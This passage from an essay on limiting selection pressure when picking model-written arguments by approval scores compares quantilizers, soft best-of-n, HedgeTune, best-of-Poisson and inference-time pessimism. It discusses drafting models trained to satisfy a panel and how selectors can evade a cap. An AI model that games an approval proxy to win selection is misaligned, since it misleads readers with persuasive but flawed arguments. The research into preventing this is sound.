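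Selection is harder to control when it happens in several stages, because the factors multiply. If an assistant picks the best of 10 drafts ten times, and a researcher keeps the best of the ten winners, the result is the best of 100. Two rounds of choosing from the top tenth can amount to choosing from the top hundredth, which in the 1% example contains only flawed arguments. The same happens within a single argument if someone builds an objection from ten paragraphs, choosing the better of two versions of each. This can make a particular objection up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. A chatbot that picks the best of 12 replies at each of seven turns, as in the persuasion experiments, can make a particular conversation up to 12⁷, or about 36 million, times as likely. MIRI reports a related weakness from Taylor's own analysis, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

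The researcher can respond by fixing a total factor in advance, dividing it among the stages and scoring whole arguments instead of paragraphs. This works for stages that the researcher controls, but editors, teachers and readers who share an argument add further stages, and they also choose on approval. The factors multiply fully only if the stages favour the same drafts. If the second panel sees through most of the arguments that fooled the first, adding that panel reduces the share of flawed arguments.

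A cap limits rare insights as much as rare flaws. Suppose that a model writes an original objection to utilitarianism once in 10,000 drafts. With a factor of 10, the researcher will publish it at most once in 1,000 tries, even if the panel recognizes its merit every time. Even an insight that reaches the top six of 64 has only a one in six chance of being picked. No method that relies only on approval can avoid this loss, because a top score does not distinguish an insight from a clever fallacy. A researcher who mainly wants new ideas could instead search without a cap and have experts study the highest-scoring drafts at length, accepting that many will be flawed. The cap would then apply only to arguments published without such study. This division is plausible when experts read the drafts as sources of ideas, but it fails if they merely choose the most convincing one, since that adds another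 stage of selection.

The people who run the selection may also want to get round the cap. An advocate who wants the best-looking objection has little reason to accept a random one from the top six, and a conscientious researcher may feel the same when the die picks the sixth-best. Drawing again is enough to break the cap. Anyone who takes three picks from the top tenth and keeps the favourite raises the factor from 10 to as much as 30. A second person could make the random pick and record the number of drafts, which would stop casual cheating within one research group. It would not stop a rival group that draws 10,000 drafts and reports none of them, and a reader who sees only the finished argument cannot tell whether the cap was kept.

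The people who supply the drafts also have incentives. In the comments on *When to Use Quantilization*, one reader imagines teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. With a pass mark, good teachers may expect to pass without teaching to the test, so only bad teachers would do so. Someone replied that nobody has shown gaming stays this limited, because every teacher might exploit the test as far as possible. Similarly, a company that trains its drafting model to satisfy the panel can raise the share of persuasive but flawed arguments in the base distribution, which a cap on selection does not change.

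### Softer ways to choose

A quantilizer treats all drafts above its threshold alike, but a cap can also let a draft's chances rise gradually with its score. In soft best-of-n selection, which Khalaf and colleagues study, the model writes n drafts and the chooser picks one at random, with each draft's probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is its score. If λ is 0, all n drafts are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If scores are converted to percentile ranks between 0 and 1, setting λ to 10 makes no draft more than about 10 times as likely as it would be without selection, however many drafts the model writes. A researcher can then enlarge the batch without strengthening the selection much.

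HedgeTune, an algorithm from the same paper, finds the best λ using a sample of drafts that have both an approval score and a true score. It raises λ until approval and true quality are no longer correlated among the drafts being picked, since beyond that point more weight on approval no longer improves quality. It can also find the best n for ordinary best-of-n and the best μ for best-of-Poisson, in which the chooser draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and keeps the best of that many drafts. For the same approval, best-of-Poisson has a KL distance at most 0.007 nats greater than ideal training with a KL penalty. Its factor is at most μ + 1, the average number of drafts.

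Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods on language models in two experiments. The first used 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a proxy score that was accurate except at the top, where higher proxy scores went with lower true ones. Even when only the top 5% were affected, well-tuned soft selection achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 drafts onwards. The second followed the design of Gao and colleagues' experiment, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell under best-of-n, while soft selection with a suitable λ reached the peak without the later decline. When a predictor's scores conflicted with the gold scores throughout, the best λ was 0, which means no selection on approval. These experiments show what is possible when the gold scores are available. Softer selection also gave small gains in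 the robot experiments described earlier, where the best setting also varied with the kind of error.

Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method, which they call inference-time pessimism. It works in two steps:

1. The model writes N drafts, and the chooser uses their scores to calculate a threshold. Drafts below the threshold get a weight of zero. Above it, the weight is the distance to the threshold divided by a caution setting β, and the threshold is set so that the weights average 1.
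2. The model then writes new drafts one at a time. The chooser accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first that it accepts. If it accepts none of the N new drafts, it returns one further draft without selection.

The largest possible weight is roughly the top of the rating scale divided by β, so β also sets a ceiling on how much likelier any draft can become. The number of drafts affects only how closely the result matches the intended weights. Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is large enough, the worst-case loss no longer depends on it:

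loss ≲ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

Here ε² is the predictor's average squared error, as before, and C measures how much likelier the comparison model's good drafts are under that model than under the base model. A larger β makes selection too weak and increases the middle term, while a smaller β makes the method rely too much on the predictor and increases the last term. The best β is about ε/√C, which reduces the loss to about √(C·ε²). No method that only samples and scores drafts can guarantee a substantially smaller loss.

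On school mathematics problems, with several models writing the answers, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method rose and then levelled off. Huang and colleagues found that performance stayed nearly steady as N increased for any fixed β they tried, but that choosing β well matters for good results. They add that accuracy can still decline with N if it starts above the guaranteed level. The guarantee only stops it from falling below that level, which could be low for a poor predictor.

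The methods can be compared at their best settings in the 1% example. The figures for the last three assume that drafts are unlimited and that approval scores are converted to percentile ranks.

| Method | Best setting | Expected quality | What the setting depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 11 drafts | 0.80 | Share and badness of flawed drafts |
| Soft best-of-n | λ about 10 | 0.77 | True scores for a sample of drafts |
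| Pessimistic method | Weight rising across the top 19% | 0.87 | Predictor's error, and C |
| Quantilizer | Top 10% | 0.95 | Share and badness of flawed drafts |

At these settings, all four methods make a draft at most about 10 or 11 times as likely as it would be without selection. Soft selection favours the very highest scores most, and in this example those belong to flawed arguments. The quantilizer spreads the increase evenly over the top tenth, so more of it reaches good, sound drafts. The example suits quantilizers because the errors are all at the very top. If errors were independent and normal, any cap would only lower expected quality, which would be 1.24 for the top tenth and 1.66 for the best of 64.

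In March 2026, Sriraman and Block proposed a variant of best-of-n that also caps selection. The right cap depends on how often the predictor ranks pairs of arguments in the wrong order, which nobody can measure directly in philosophy.

A predictor's score could also be reduced for drafts that look unlike those it was trained on. Measuring unfamiliarity does not require an answer key, but someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be. The penalty makes sense against extremal Goodhart, where the predictor fails on strange inputs, but it is less suited to philosophy. It would probably not have lowered the score of the worthless critique that Claude Opus 4 rated 0.9, because that critique repeated a stock reply to the type of argument it criticized. An original objection would lose points because it is unfamiliar almost by definition.

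### Setting the cap without a true score

HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration. For objections to utilitarianism, the closest substitute is scores from the slower, stronger panel described earlier. Even if that panel made no mistakes, calibration could go wrong because persuasive flawed arguments are rare. In the 1% example, a random sample of 200 drafts would contain none of them 13% of the time. HedgeTune would then find no peak and would recommend selecting as strongly as possible. Adding the drafts that the predictor scored highest would help, as long as the calculation corrected for the fact that they weren't chosen at random.

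Huang and colleagues' β is no easier to set, because ε² and C both depend on true quality. The researchers concede that ε² and C may be unknown.

A hard cap needs less information. The researcher chooses the largest acceptable chance of publishing a persuasive flawed argument and divides it by an upper limit on the share of such arguments in the base distribution. The result is the largest safe factor. A random pick from the top k of N drafts has a factor of N/k, and best-of-n has a factor of n. If the slow panel finds no persuasive flawed argument in 300 random drafts, the share is below 1% with about 95% confidence. A factor of 10 then keeps the risk below 10%, wherever the flawed arguments rank. A new model or a new kind of question would need a new sample.

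This procedure won't find the setting with the highest quality, but it doesn't require anyone to know the whole relation between approval and quality. It still depends on the slow panel's judgment. If the slow panel's members have the same mistaken intuition as the first panel, they will underestimate the share and allow too large a factor.
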